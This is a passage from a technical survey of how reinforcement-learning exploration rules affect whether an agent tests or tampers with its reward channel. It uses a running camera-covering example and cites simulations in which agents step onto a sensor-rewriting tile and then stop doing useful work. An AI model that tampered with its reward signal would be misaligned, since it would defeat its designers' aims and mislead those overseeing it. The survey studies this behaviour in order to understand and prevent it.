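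The test is much easier to complete if partial progress is preserved. If paper left on the desk is still there the next day, an agent that acts randomly 10% of the time needs about 300 steps on average to make three particular moves in order. With the 1/*t* schedule, the expected number of times it makes a particular move reaches one after about 12,000 steps, but reaches three only after about 6 trillion. Forced random actions could complete a long test only if the agent kept exploring at a steady rate and its surroundings preserved its progress. An agent that chose whole plans at random and followed them to the end would avoid this problem, but its designers would first need a list of plans that included the test.

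### The same errors under other rules

If the approximation drops the signal hypothesis, optimism and information gain fail in the same way as Thompson sampling. An optimistic agent has no high reward to pursue, and an agent that seeks information has no uncertainty to reduce. A Bayes-optimal planner also works forever, because it plans only for futures to which it assigns positive probability.

A small ensemble can nevertheless make an optimistic agent more likely to test. If the agent uses the signal hypothesis's exact probability of 0.05 and a constant of 2, tampering scores 0.589 and the agent works. If instead one member of a ten-model ensemble represents the signal hypothesis, tampering has an average reward of 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.24, so it scores 0.76 and the agent tampers in the first round. About 40% of ensembles include at least one such member, so the chance of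 a test rises from zero to about 40%.

Raising the probability of the signal hypothesis to 0.3 similarly lowers the smallest constant that leads to tampering from about 2.1 to 0.44. For rules that value information, the same error mainly makes the agent run the neutral probe earlier. The bonus needed to make the probe better than working falls from 0.175 to 0.057 per bit, and information-directed sampling probes in the first round with certainty.

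These rules also repeat the neutral probe if the approximation keeps 5% probability on a refuted signal hypothesis, because the probe's expected information gain stays above zero even though the agent already has that information. The table uses an optimism constant of 2, an information bonus of 0.2 per bit, and 20 rounds for the planner. The last column shows behaviour after a test has refuted the signal hypothesis.

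| Rule | Exact beliefs (0.05) | Hypothesis dropped | One of ten fixed models holds it | Probability raised to 0.3 | 5% kept after refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | tampers after 20 rounds on average | never tests | tampers after 10 rounds on average | tampers after 3.3 rounds on average | tampers in 5% of rounds |
| Optimism, average plus uncertainty | never tests | never tests | tampers in round 1 | tampers in round 1 | works; with a constant of 2.1, tampers in every round |
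| Optimism, original quantile rule | tampers in round 21 | never tests | tampers in round 11 | tampers in round 4 | tampers in every round from 21 |
| Reward plus information bonus | probes in round 1 | never tests | probes in round 1 | probes in round 1 | probes in every round |
| Information-directed sampling | probes after 2.5 rounds on average | never tests | probes after 1.25 rounds on average | probes in round 1 | probes in 40% of rounds |
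| Bayes-optimal planning | probes in round 1 | never tests | probes in round 1 | probes in round 1 | probes until three rounds remain |

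## Simulations of agents with explicit beliefs

The proofs mostly describe what an agent does eventually, or the most reward it could lose. Simulations show what an agent does in its first few hundred steps, when its planning is also imperfect. Few published simulations involve tampering, but several show which uncertainties each exploration rule leads an agent to resolve.

### A maze with a hidden dispenser

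Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared several agents in a maze of 10 by 10 tiles. One tile is a dispenser, which gives a reward of 100 on about three-quarters of the steps the agent spends there. The agent receives a reward of −1 for moving over an empty tile and −10 for bumping into a wall. It can see only which neighbouring tiles are walls, so it can't recognise the dispenser until it receives a reward there. The researchers ran each agent 50 times.

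Their main agent approximates Bayes-optimal planning. It starts with 100 equally likely hypotheses, one for each tile where the dispenser might be, and averages its predictions over all of them. Before every move it simulates 600 six-step futures and takes the action that leads to the best results. The Thompson sampler uses the same planner, but draws one location, acts for six steps as if the dispenser were there, then draws again.

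Thompson sampling did much worse. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a master's thesis on the same software, reports that none of the 50 Thompson sampling runs found the dispenser in the first 50 steps. One reason is that the agent commits to the tile it has drawn until its next draw. It keeps waiting after four steps on an empty tile, although a real dispenser would have had only a 0.4% chance (0.25⁴) of giving no reward in that time. The other reason is that the planner simulates only six moves ahead. At most 28 of the 100 tiles are within six moves of the starting corner, even without walls. When the agent draws a tile farther away, no simulated future reaches the dispenser, so the agent has no useful plan.

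Reducing one of these problems worsens the other, because a longer commitment wastes more time on empty tiles and a shorter planning horizon puts more tiles out of reach. Thompson sampling plans with one hypothesis at a time, so each simulated future takes less computation. This advantage does not show up when agents are compared on equal sample budgets. When Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents a horizon of ten steps and a tenth of a second per move, the gap narrowed. Thompson sampling also beat an agent that learned by taking random actions 5% of the time, whose average reward was still negative after 200 steps.

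The same limits would affect a Thompson sampler with a camera. If a tampering test took seven steps and the planner looked six steps ahead, the agent wouldn't run the test even after drawing the signal hypothesis, because no simulated future would include the test's reward. The agent might then look safe until somebody gave it a better planner.

### What the list of hypotheses leaves open

The researchers also gave the Bayes agent a wider set of beliefs, in which it was uncertain about each tile separately and didn't know how many dispensers there were. With the narrow list, the first reward of 100 rules out every location but one, so the agent stops exploring. With the wider beliefs, finding one dispenser reveals nothing about the unvisited tiles, and the agent sometimes leaves the dispenser to look for a better one. It explored considerably more of the maze as a result.

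It is unclear how wider beliefs affect reward. Aslanides and colleagues write that the agent performed significantly better with them, whereas Aslanides had reported that it performed considerably worse. Both give plausible explanations, the first being that wider beliefs make an agent less likely to settle too early, and the second that they give it more to learn.

Another result suggests caution about all the reward comparisons in this maze. Aslanides found that two agents that ignored reward and only looked for unpredictable observations earned more reward than the Bayes agent. This was partly luck, since the dispenser was the only unpredictable thing in the maze, but a Bayes-optimal agent should still have done at least as well. Aslanides considered a software bug and a weakness in the planner, found both implausible, and left the result unexplained. Part of the explanation may be that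 every run used the same maze. Bayes-optimal planning gives the highest average reward over all the mazes the agent considers possible, but other agents can earn more in a particular maze.

The finding about exploration matters more for the camera. An agent with hypotheses only about the box would have nothing left to test once it understood the box, but one also uncertain about the camera would still have something to learn.

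### The simplest hypothesis that still fits

One of the agents acts on a single hypothesis, the simplest that its observations have not ruled out, and moves to the next simplest only when an observation contradicts it. All 100 locations are about equally simple to describe, so the researchers ranked them row by row from the starting corner.

If the dispenser gives a reward on every step, this agent does well. One visit is enough to rule out a tile, so the agent checks the tiles in order and finds the nearby dispenser sooner than the Bayes agent, which often goes deep into the maze and neglects the tiles near the start. If the dispenser gives a reward only three-quarters of the time, the agent never leaves the starting tile and gets no reward. It first guesses that the dispenser is on that tile, and each step without a reward makes this guess less likely but never impossible. After 200 steps,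 the guess has a probability of about 1 in 10¹²⁰.

An agent can therefore rely on a single best guess if its own actions would quickly contradict a wrong one, but ordinary work never contradicts the world-state hypothesis. An agent that keeps only its best guess would leave the camera alone or cover it at once, depending on which of the two hypotheses it ranked higher, so the argument about description lengths matters more for it than for an agent that weighs several hypotheses. Noise could make the guess even harder to change. If the camera sometimes misread numbers at random, a reading of 1 from a covered camera wouldn't strictly contradict the world-state hypothesis, and the agent could run the test and still not change its mind.

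Keeping several hypotheses doesn't always help. Aslanides also simulated a Bayes agent that started in a corner and believed that the neighbouring tiles were very probably traps, each with a penalty of 5 per step forever. The penalty for waiting in the corner was only 1 per step, so the agent waited there for the whole run, although the maze had no traps. A strong belief that people would switch the agent off for touching the camera could likewise keep it from ever finding out whether the belief was true. A Thompson sampler is harder to deter this way, because it would leave the corner once it drew a hypothesis with no trap and a dispenser within reach.

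### Agents caught by noise

Three agents in these experiments seek knowledge instead of reward. One maximises information gain. The other two, Shannon and Square, are early knowledge-seeking agents that noise can distract, because they receive more utility for observations they had considered unlikely.

To show the difference, Aslanides placed a tile that produces random observations next to the starting position. The Shannon and Square agents stayed there and stopped exploring, while the information-gain agent ignored the tile. In the ordinary maze, the dispenser was a weaker source of noise. The agents there visited, on average, the following shares of the reachable tiles in 200 steps.

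| Agent | List of 100 locations | Separate beliefs about each tile |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 77% | 99% |
| Square | 66% | 87% |
| Shannon | 66% | 73% |

With the list of locations, even the information-gain agent has nothing left to learn after finding the dispenser. It then wanders at random while the other two agents stay and watch the dispenser, which accounts for at least part of its lead over them. The gap between Shannon and Square in the last column is probably due to the planner, which needs rewards to have an upper limit to compare plans properly. Shannon's reward has no such limit.

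*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that better planning wouldn't remove the attraction to noise. It works out the best possible behaviour under several such rewards, using the example of a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display dark from then on, or play with the display, which shows random colours and teaches it nothing about the alarm.

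The startup observation carries 2 bits of surprise whether or not the agent inspects, but if it does inspect, one of those bits answers a question about the alarm. Afterwards, the live display supplies another bit each time it changes, while the dark one supplies none. Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent maximising the Shannon or Square reward always skips the inspection, however patient it is. An agent with a commonly used bonus for rarely seen observations also skips it if it acts for at least 64 steps, as does an agent that seeks influence over what it will see next.

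In the camera example, a decisive test of the reward channel resolves 0.286 bits of uncertainty, but only once, while a coin provides 1 bit of surprise on every toss. An agent that sought surprise would watch the coin and might never test the camera. This would be a poor safeguard because the agent wouldn't do its job either.

Rewarding an agent for changes in its beliefs can also go wrong, depending on how the designer measures them. Viteri and colleagues examine a measure that adds up the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. A decisive test moves one to 1 and the other to 0, a total change of 1. Three readings from a probe that is right 75% of the time produce an expected total of 1.175 because the agent's beliefs can move back and forth, even though the agent is still uncertain at the end. With this measure, an agent could prefer an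 unreliable neutral probe to a decisive one. Ordinary information gain, summed over the whole run without discounting, avoids the problem when the list of hypotheses is finite, because it gives a higher score to any strictly more informative way of exploring.

### A tile that rewrites the agent's percepts

The thesis includes one experiment on tampering. Aslanides added to the maze a blue tile that lets the agent modify its own sensors. Once the agent steps on it, the agent receives the largest reward the software can safely represent, about 10¹⁶, at every step.

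The Bayes agent searched for the dispenser as usual until the blue tile came within its six-step planning horizon, then went straight to the tile. After that, every action gave the maximum reward, and the agent stopped doing anything useful.

The agent turned towards the tile before it had ever stepped on one, so its model must already have included the tile's effect. The experiment therefore shows an agent using a known opportunity to tamper, not testing whether tampering works. The size of the new reward also makes the result less surprising. The dispenser can give at most 600 in six steps, whereas a single step with the new reward would have been worth about 900 on average even if the agent had thought the tile had only a one in ten trillion chance of working. A reward closer to the dispenser's 100 would have better tested how the agent weighs an uncertain gain.

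*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) extended the experiment to four versions of the tile. The original version replaces the reward signal. The others replace the function that calculates reward, the observations, or the function that produces the observations, so that the agent sees gold wherever it goes. In mazes from 7 to 20 tiles wide, agents with limited computing power sometimes did not notice that they could tamper, but agents with a long enough planning horizon tampered consistently.

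The dependence on the horizon agrees with the worked example, where a planner with few rounds left didn't tamper. Here, though, the agents cared about the distant future but couldn't simulate it, a limit that better planning would remove. These agents all approximate Bayes-optimal planning, so the experiments don't show how Thompson sampling, optimism or an information-gain objective would respond to the tile.

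### Rewards that the agent earns but cannot see

In a larger group of simulations, agents don't always see their rewards. In a monitored decision process, the agent earns a reward at every step, but a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees it. The monitor might be a sensor that the agent can switch on, or a supervisor who is sometimes away. The agent's goal is to maximise its total reward, including the rewards it doesn't see.

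Parisi and colleagues describe a corridor with two coins and a button, where a numerical example makes the failure of optimism clearer. Suppose the corridor has seven cells and the agent starts in the second. A small coin with a reward of 0.1 lies one move to the left, and a large coin with a reward of 1 lies five moves to the right. Collecting either coin ends the episode. Pressing the button takes one step and gives a reward of -0.2, but lets the agent see the coin's reward. The discount factor is 0.99.

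An optimistic agent starts by assuming that both coins are worth 1. It values its plans as follows.

| Plan | Value the agent expects | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left coin | 1 | 0.1 |
| Take the right coin | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Press, then take the left coin | 0.79 | −0.10 |
| Press, then take the right coin | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The agent takes the left coin without pressing, and makes the same choice in every later episode because it never sees that the coin is worth only 0.1.

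Posterior sampling, the version of Thompson sampling for tasks with many steps, fails for a related reason. Suppose the agent knows that one coin is large and the other small, and considers both arrangements equally likely. It acts as if the arrangement it draws were certain, so pressing the button would only reduce its reward by 0.2. It goes right in half of its episodes and left in the rest, earning 0.53 on average. One press would let it earn 0.96 in every later episode. The agent would press only if some plausible hypothesis made pressing part of the best plan, for instance if the button itself might give a reward. Parisi and colleagues note that adding information gain can overcome this by making an informative action worthwhile even when it reduces immediate reward, but that the necessary beliefs are often impractical to compute even in small problems.

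Their own method keeps exploration separate from reward. At each step *t*, the agent finds the combination of state and action it has tried least often, and *N* is the number of times it has tried it. If log *t* / *N* is above a fixed threshold, the agent goes there and tries it again. Otherwise it does whatever it currently estimates to be best. A threshold of 1 requires about 9 trials of each combination by step 10,000 and 14 by step one million, so exploration takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time. The agent also learns a separate set of predictions about how to reach each combination, which don't depend on seeing any reward.

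The researchers tested this in small grids containing hazards such as quicksand and toxic clouds, and in River Swim, where a current pushes the agent away from the larger reward. They combined each environment with five monitors. One hid each non-zero reward half the time. The other four subtracted 0.2 from the agent's reward for asking to see a reward, for keeping a monitor switched on, for consulting whichever of several experts was available, or for taking each step in a sequence that eventually unlocked the rewards. Over 100 runs of each combination, their method was the only one that found the best behaviour in the vast majority of runs in every combination. Optimism was ideal when the agent saw every reward and its actions had predictable results, but it failed when half the rewards were hidden at random. The five competing methods used optimism, random actions or bonuses for rarely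 tried actions. None sampled from a posterior or calculated information gain, so the evidence here against posterior sampling comes from the argument about the corridor rather than from the experiment.

If an agent with a camera could use this method, it would run both the tampering test and the neutral probe, because the method tries every action in every state, whatever the agent believes about reward. Separating exploration from reward solves the button problem by removing any reason the agent might have had to leave the camera alone.

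Kazemipour and colleagues direct exploration more narrowly, at rewards the agent has never seen. Their agent keeps its pessimism and its search for unseen rewards in separate episodes. In a search episode, if it has tried an action *n* times without seeing the reward, it estimates the chance of seeing it next time as at most

1 − e^(−*c*/*n*),

where *c* sets how readily the agent gives up. With *c* = 3, the estimate is 26% after ten failures and 3% after a hundred. The number of search episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total, so they soon become rare.

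In a test world called Bottleneck, some states carry a penalty of 10 that the agent can never see. The earlier method kept visiting them because nothing corrected its initial random guess about their rewards. The new agent learned to avoid them and reach the treasure, even when the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time, though it learned more slowly at that rate. It did better than the earlier method in 43 of 48 combinations of world and monitor, and about equally well in the other five. When the researchers told the agent in advance how the 5% monitor worked, it needed about 30% fewer steps.

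In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) used neural networks to estimate rewards in a world with more than 10¹⁸ states, too many to list. A robot tends eight plants. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for overwatering, and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It can also ask for monitoring, but loses 0.2 per step for doing so.

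The researchers compared ways of handling rewards that the robot didn't see. One robot learned to predict them from the rewards it had seen. It soon stopped asking for monitoring and kept watering correctly. Another recorded every unseen reward as 0, so in its records, watering a dry plant earned 0.8 with monitoring and 0 without it. It kept asking for monitoring throughout training.

The robot that filled in zeros behaved as if the signal hypothesis were true, since a reward it didn't receive didn't count, while the robot that predicted unseen rewards behaved as if the world-state hypothesis were true. Neither robot had tested which hypothesis was right; the designers had made that choice when they wrote the learning rule. Predicting rewards also carries a risk, because the network may apply what it learned in monitored states to unmonitored states where those lessons don't hold. Mohammedalamen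 and Bowling reduce this risk by training several reward models and acting on the more pessimistic ones.

### From hidden rewards to false ones

All three studies of monitored decision processes assume that the monitor is truthful, meaning that it shows the agent either its actual reward or nothing. Kazemipour and colleagues explain that without this assumption the monitor could return any number, such as a constant 0, and the agent could learn nothing from it.

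A card in front of the camera breaks the assumption that the monitor is truthful, because the monitor then reports a reward that the designers would say the agent hasn't earned. An agent built on that assumption has no hypothesis under which the reading is false, so it would record 1 as the true reward for covering the camera and keep covering it. Good performance in worlds where the assumption holds is therefore no evidence that an agent would handle a corrupted reward well.

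The button also resembles a neutral probe more than a tampering test, since pressing it offers no reward. The simulations therefore support the claim that optimistic agents neglect neutral probes, but not the claim that they neglect tampering tests, and the worked example suggests they don't.

*Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) compares sampling with information-seeking, though its agents have no way to tamper with their reward. The agents moved on a three-by-three frozen lake with a frisbee in one of two places and a hole in the other. One agent used active inference, which chooses actions both to reach preferred outcomes and to reduce uncertainty. Another used a method based on Thompson sampling. Without the reward, both still sought information, while agents without explicit beliefs did not. But the sampling agent averaged its estimates over 50 draws before choosing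 an action. Averaging removes much of the randomness that makes Thompson sampling act on an unlikely hypothesis, so the result provides little evidence about how often a true Thompson sampler would do so.

No published simulation appears to give Thompson sampling, optimism and an information-gain objective the same choice about whether to tamper. These experiments also do not test Cohen and Hutter's prediction that a Bayesian agent unsure which hypothesis is true would benefit from experimenting with tampering, while a sufficiently pessimistic one would not.

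The software for the maze experiments already includes a Thompson sampler and an information-gain agent, so it could be a starting point. The experimenters would need to make the agent uncertain whether the blue tile changes its reward, and add another tile that reveals the answer without offering a large reward. They would also need to reduce the payoff from 10¹⁶ to something near the dispenser's 100, and place both tiles within six steps of the agent. Otherwise the size of the payoff or the planner's limits could hide any difference between the exploration rules.

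## Experiments with neural-network estimates of uncertainty

The agents in the maze kept a list of hypotheses with a probability for each one. An agent that learns with a neural network can't do this, because the network's weights have far too many possible settings to list. To use Thompson sampling, designers need a way to produce different settings that all fit the data. The agent will then test its reward channel only if at least one of these settings predicts a high reward for doing so.

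### Drawing a hypothesis from a network

In a bootstrapped ensemble, each new reward enters each network's data only with some probability, such as 50%, so the networks learn from different samples. The agent draws a hypothesis by picking a network at random. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which the agent keeps the same network for a fixed number of steps, which would let it finish a test that takes several steps.

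Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a second network with fixed random weights to each member of the ensemble. Each member's prediction is the sum of its two networks' outputs, and training adjusts the first network so that the sum fits the data. The members' predictions therefore agree where there is data and differ elsewhere, because training there doesn't cancel out the second network's random output. For linear models with Gaussian noise and priors, this procedure draws exact samples from the posterior.

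Dropout needs only one network. At each prediction, the software randomly switches off some of the network's units, and the agent treats the result as a draw from its beliefs. Osband and colleagues prove that the spread of these draws doesn't depend on the amount of data. If the agent saw each past result a thousand more times, it would be exactly as uncertain as before.

A last-layer Bayesian fit also uses one network, whose final hidden layer turns each situation into a list of numbers called features. The designers fit a linear formula that predicts reward from these features. The formula's coefficients have an exact posterior, so the agent can draw one set of them from it. The method ignores uncertainty about the features.

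An epistemic neural network takes an extra input, the index, alongside the description of the situation. Each value of the index gives one complete set of predictions, so the agent samples a hypothesis by sampling an index. An ensemble is a simple case in which the index determines which member to use.

### Rare rewards and long paths

Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, compared many such methods on problems made from real data and on an artificial one that requires exploration. In one of the real-data problems, the agent decides whether to eat each of a series of mushrooms, some of them poisonous. In the artificial problem, a wheel, the agent sees a random point in a disc each round and chooses among five actions. The first always gives a reward of about 1.2. The others give about 1.0, except when the point is near the rim, where one of them gives about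 50. Which action gives the large reward depends on which quarter of the disc the point is in.

The table gives each method's total regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random, averaged over 50 runs. The researchers chose these settings in advance, without tuning them. The percentages in the headings are the share of the disc where a reward of 50 is available.

| Method | Mushrooms | Wheel, 75% | Wheel, 9.75% | Wheel, 2% |
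|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, no added exploration | 7 | 25 | 105 | 104 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 6 | 6 | 103 | 102 |
| Dropout | 6 | 44 | 108 | 104 |
| Variational fit | 4 | 8 | 102 | 103 |
| Last-layer Bayesian fit | 2 | 1 | 11 | 53 |

All the methods did well with the mushrooms, but those results were a poor guide to the results in the last two columns. An agent that always took the safe first action would score about 120 on the 9.75% wheel and 104 on the 2% wheel, so most of these agents were stuck on that action most of the time.

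The warm-up, in which each agent took every action three times, partly explains why. On the 9.75% wheel, there is a 74% chance that none of these tries gives a reward of 50, so most agents began learning without having seen one. Riquelme and colleagues suggest that the bootstrapped networks mostly agreed and so kept choosing the first action. The last-layer fit probably did better because its formula for each action stays uncertain until the agent has tried that action in a variety of places. Settings also mattered, as the bootstrapped ensemble's score on the 9.75% wheel fell from 103 to 63 with settings tuned on the mushroom problem.

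A tampering test that takes several steps is more like a task that Osband and colleagues used. The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with *N* rows and *N* columns, falls one row per step, and moves left or right. If it moves right every time, it gets a reward of 1 at the end. Each move right reduces its total reward by 0.01/*N*, and every other path gives a total of zero or less. An agent that moves at random needs about 2ᴺ episodes to find the reward, or roughly a million when *N* is 20. Until then, as with an untried camera, the agent has no experience suggesting that the steps lead to a reward.

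The researchers used ensembles of 20 small networks on grids up to 60 wide, with five runs of each. An ordinary bootstrapped ensemble failed on the larger grids, because networks that have seen only zero rewards may learn to predict zero everywhere. Pulling each network's weights towards their random starting values hardly helped. With prior functions, learning time grew roughly with the cube of the grid's width. In a second task, where the agent had to swing a pole upright and was penalized for moving, only the ensemble with prior functions ever earned a positive reward.

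Prior functions work even though none of them describes the route to the reward. If an ensemble member happens to predict a good reward for an unfamiliar state, the agent will go there when it draws that member. An agent might therefore cover its camera without any idea of why that would be rewarding. Another member might predict a high reward for showing the camera a card with 0.2 on it, so random priors can also lead an agent to run neutral probes. A Thompson sampler with exact beliefs would never run such probes in the worked example.

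Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, tested several of these methods on the same task with a grid of 20, running each ten times for 10,000 episodes. The ensemble with prior functions needed about 5,210 episodes. The last-layer fit and a network trained only on randomly reweighted past data never found the reward. The last-layer fit's failure is surprising, since it succeeded on the wheel. Vashishtha attributes the failure to the method ignoring uncertainty about how the network represents states it has never visited, and in the grid the reward lies beyond such states.

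Vashishtha also trained networks on points in a ring and measured their uncertainty about the empty centre. The ensemble with prior functions had 0.54 nats of uncertainty there, dropout had 0.36 and an ordinary ensemble had 0.29. A variational fit had only 0.07, slightly less than on the ring, where it had plenty of data.

Vashishtha's method solved the grid in about 602 episodes by adding invented experiences to the agent's data, in which random actions in random states give rewards between 0 and 1. The method's inventor made this comparison, so the size of the advantage needs independent confirmation. The invented experiences are supposed to lose weight as real ones accumulate, but if every real step counted, the average weight of the invented experiences after 100,000 steps would be about 0.004%, even if those steps had taught the agent nothing about unvisited states. Vashishtha therefore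 counts steps according to how much their results surprise the agent. Under the simpler count, an agent's doubts about its camera would fade during ordinary work, although with exact beliefs they would stay the same.

### Which outcomes go together

A network can predict each outcome well on its own and still give the agent no reason to run a test. Suppose two agents in the worked example both assign a 5% chance to the neutral probe producing a changing reward, and a 5% chance to covering the camera giving a reward of 1 instead of 0.2. The first agent correctly treats both outcomes as dependent on whether the signal hypothesis is true, while the second treats them as unrelated.

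| Probe | Covering the camera | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| changing reward | 1 | 5% | 0.25% |
| changing reward | 0.2 | 0% | 4.75% |
| steady reward | 1 | 0% | 4.75% |
| steady reward | 0.2 | 95% | 90.25% |

If the probe produces a changing reward, the first agent becomes certain that covering the camera will give a reward of 1. The second agent still thinks the chance is 5%, so it goes back to work. The probe is expected to give the first agent 0.286 bits of information about covering the camera and the second agent none.

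The usual score for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so lower is better. If the signal hypothesis is true, both agents score 3.0 on each outcome separately, but on the pair of outcomes the first scores 3.0 and the second 6.0. Designers who scored only predictions of single outcomes would therefore see no difference between an agent that can learn from the probe and one that can't.

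The second agent might still run the tampering test under Thompson sampling, since it only has to draw a high reward for covering the camera. But it must treat that reward as fixed but unknown, rather than random. If it thought that covering the camera had a 5% chance of giving a reward of 1 each time, every draw would predict the average reward, 0.24, and the agent would always work. Osband and colleagues warn that distributional reinforcement learning, a popular family of methods, estimates this kind of randomness. After seeing many heads and tails, such a method learns that a coin gives 0 or 1, whereas an agent's uncertainty about the coin's bias should shrink towards zero.

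Outcomes also need to go together from one step to the next. Suppose the agent must fetch paper before it can cover the camera. Its estimate *X* of the value of fetching paper should be as uncertain as its estimate *Y* of the value of covering the camera. Many variational methods instead treat *X* and *Y* as independent and minimise their average squared difference, which is

(mean of *X* − mean of *Y*)² + variance of *X* + variance of *Y*.

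This is smallest when the variance of *X* is zero. The agent becomes certain that fetching paper is worth only the average of 0.24, so it never fetches paper. An ensemble avoids this because each member learns from its own prediction about the next step. A member that predicts a reward of 1 for covering the camera will also predict a high value for fetching paper.

### Choosing which answers to show raters

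Developers of language models often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a human rater will prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Estimates of uncertainty about the reward model can help developers choose which answers to show the raters.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways to choose which answers to show a simulated rater. For each prompt, a small language model generated 100 answers, and an agent picked two for the rater to compare. One agent picked at random. A second favoured answers with high predicted rewards but had no estimate of its uncertainty. The other two used an epistemic neural network made of ten small networks. One of them followed a rule called infomax, which picks the pair for which the ten networks' predictions of the comparison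 vary most. The other used double Thompson sampling, which draws one network and picks the answer it scores highest, then keeps drawing until a network scores a different answer highest and picks that one too.

Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed only about 3,000 comparisons to reach the quality that random choice reached after 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept requesting comparisons of answers already known to be poor. Dwaracherla and colleagues also compared the epistemic network with a single network after 40,000 comparisons. The two scored about equally on single preferences, but the epistemic network scored much better on pairs of preferences.

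Double Thompson sampling is unusually good at testing minority views because it needs two different answers to compare. Suppose nine networks rate one answer highest and the tenth rates another highest. Ordinary Thompson sampling would choose the tenth network's top answer 10% of the time. The double version makes up to 30 draws to find a second answer, so it would compare the two top answers about 96% of the time.

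Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used a larger language model, 16 answers per prompt and an ensemble of 100 networks with prior functions. Like infomax, their agent chose the pair of answers on which the ensemble disagreed most. If a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, it would compare "positive" with "Neutral" rather than two ways of saying "positive". With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched standard training with 200,000. The researchers also predict a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but that is an extrapolation from a fitted curve.

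Part of the tenfold saving came from updating the reward model and language model after every batch of comparisons, not from the choice of pairs. The experiment didn't include Thompson sampling, so it doesn't overturn the earlier ranking. The task may also have been easier for infomax because the language model kept improving, so there were probably fewer poor answers to waste comparisons on.

*POETS* (2026) describes a method that uses no separate reward model. It trains an ensemble of language models on different random samples of the data, which approximates Thompson sampling. Any hypothesis about reward is then implicit in each model's behavior, so designers would find it harder to inspect.

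These experiments differ from the camera example in two ways. The agent loses no reward by exploring, because showing a rater a poor answer doesn't count against it. Also, in both the 2024 and 2026 experiments, the simulator that compared answers during training also judged the final results, so an answer that exploited a weakness in the simulator would have counted as an improvement. Such answers were possible in the 2024 experiments because the simulator matched real people's choices only about 75% of the time. The experiments show that estimates of uncertainty help an agent learn what its raters reward, but not whether the agent would also learn what the designers wanted.

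### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement within an ensemble reveals an error only if some members don't make it. Riquelme and colleagues thought that shared predictions might have kept the bootstrapped networks stuck on the wheel task. When they tuned the ensemble size, the best versions had only two or three networks, and increasing the number to ten made no significant difference. Vashishtha describes the same problem in tasks with rare rewards, where all members learn from the same unrewarded experience and so tend to make similar predictions about states they haven't visited.

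Members of the reward-model ensembles can also share errors because they all use the same pretrained language model to read the prompt and answer. Only the small networks that follow it differ. If the language model represents two answers identically, each member will score them equally, whatever its random prior. The better scores on pairs in the 2024 study show that the members disagreed in useful ways, but they don't measure how often all ten made the same mistake.

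Sharing a language model could make it much more likely that every member misses an unlikely hypothesis. If each of 100 members independently had a 5% chance of representing the signal hypothesis, the chance that none did would be 0.6%. If the shared model instead gave all of them the hypothesis together, with a 5% chance, or none of them, the chance that none did would be 95%.

### Two numbers that always match

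What a network predicts for a covered camera depends on its starting weights and design, not on ordinary data, as a small invented example shows. Suppose each member of an ensemble predicts that

reward = *u* × (number on the box) + *v* × (camera's reading).

From ordinary days, the member learns only that *u* + *v* = 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes *u* and *v* by equal amounts at each step, so their difference *d* = *u* − *v* keeps its random starting value. When the agent covers the camera, the box shows 0.2 and the camera reads 1, so the member predicts a reward of 0.6 − 0.4*d*. Working gives 0.6, so every member with *d* below zero will choose to tamper. On average, half the members will do so, however many ordinary days they have learned from. Bootstrapping makes no difference, because the box and camera readings match in every sample of ordinary days.

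Now suppose the software multiplies the number on the box by 3 before passing it to the network. This changes the scale of one input but not the evidence. Gradient descent then changes the weight on the box three times as fast. If both weights start near zero, the box ends up accounting for 90% of the prediction on an ordinary day and the camera for 10%, so the member predicts a reward of only 0.28 for covering the camera. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, about one member in 80,000 will choose to tamper.

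Prior functions also depend on a scale that the designers choose. Suppose the members' predictions for covering the camera follow a bell curve with an average of 0.2. An ensemble of 20 has an 85% chance of including a member that predicts more reward for tampering than for working if the standard deviation is 0.3, but less than a 0.1% chance if it is 0.1. Osband and colleagues tried different scales in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, and found that the prior network could be critical to successful exploration.

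Designers therefore can't tell from a method's score on the wheel or the grid whether a particular ensemble would cover the camera. Before letting the agent act on the ensemble's predictions, they could check more directly by giving each member inputs in which the box and the camera show different numbers, and comparing its predictions for working and tampering.

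## Evidence from language models trained by reinforcement learning

Most language models trained with rewards have a single network, with no ensemble or list of hypotheses to inspect. The network takes the text so far and gives a probability for every possible next word. This mapping from text to probabilities is its policy. The software samples a word, adds it to the text and repeats until the model has produced an answer or an action, such as editing a file.

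Nathan Lambert's chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, from a book on training language models with human feedback, describes the training loop. The policy generates answers to prompts, a reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In programming tasks, the scorer is often a program that runs tests. Researchers call either kind of scorer a grader.

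The agent with the camera observes its reward, but a language model in this training loop usually doesn't see its score, which goes only to the optimiser. The model therefore can't hold up a card, look at the reward and revise its beliefs. If anything like an experiment takes place, the training process carries it out by sampling varied answers and updating the weights based on the results.

### Exploring by sampling

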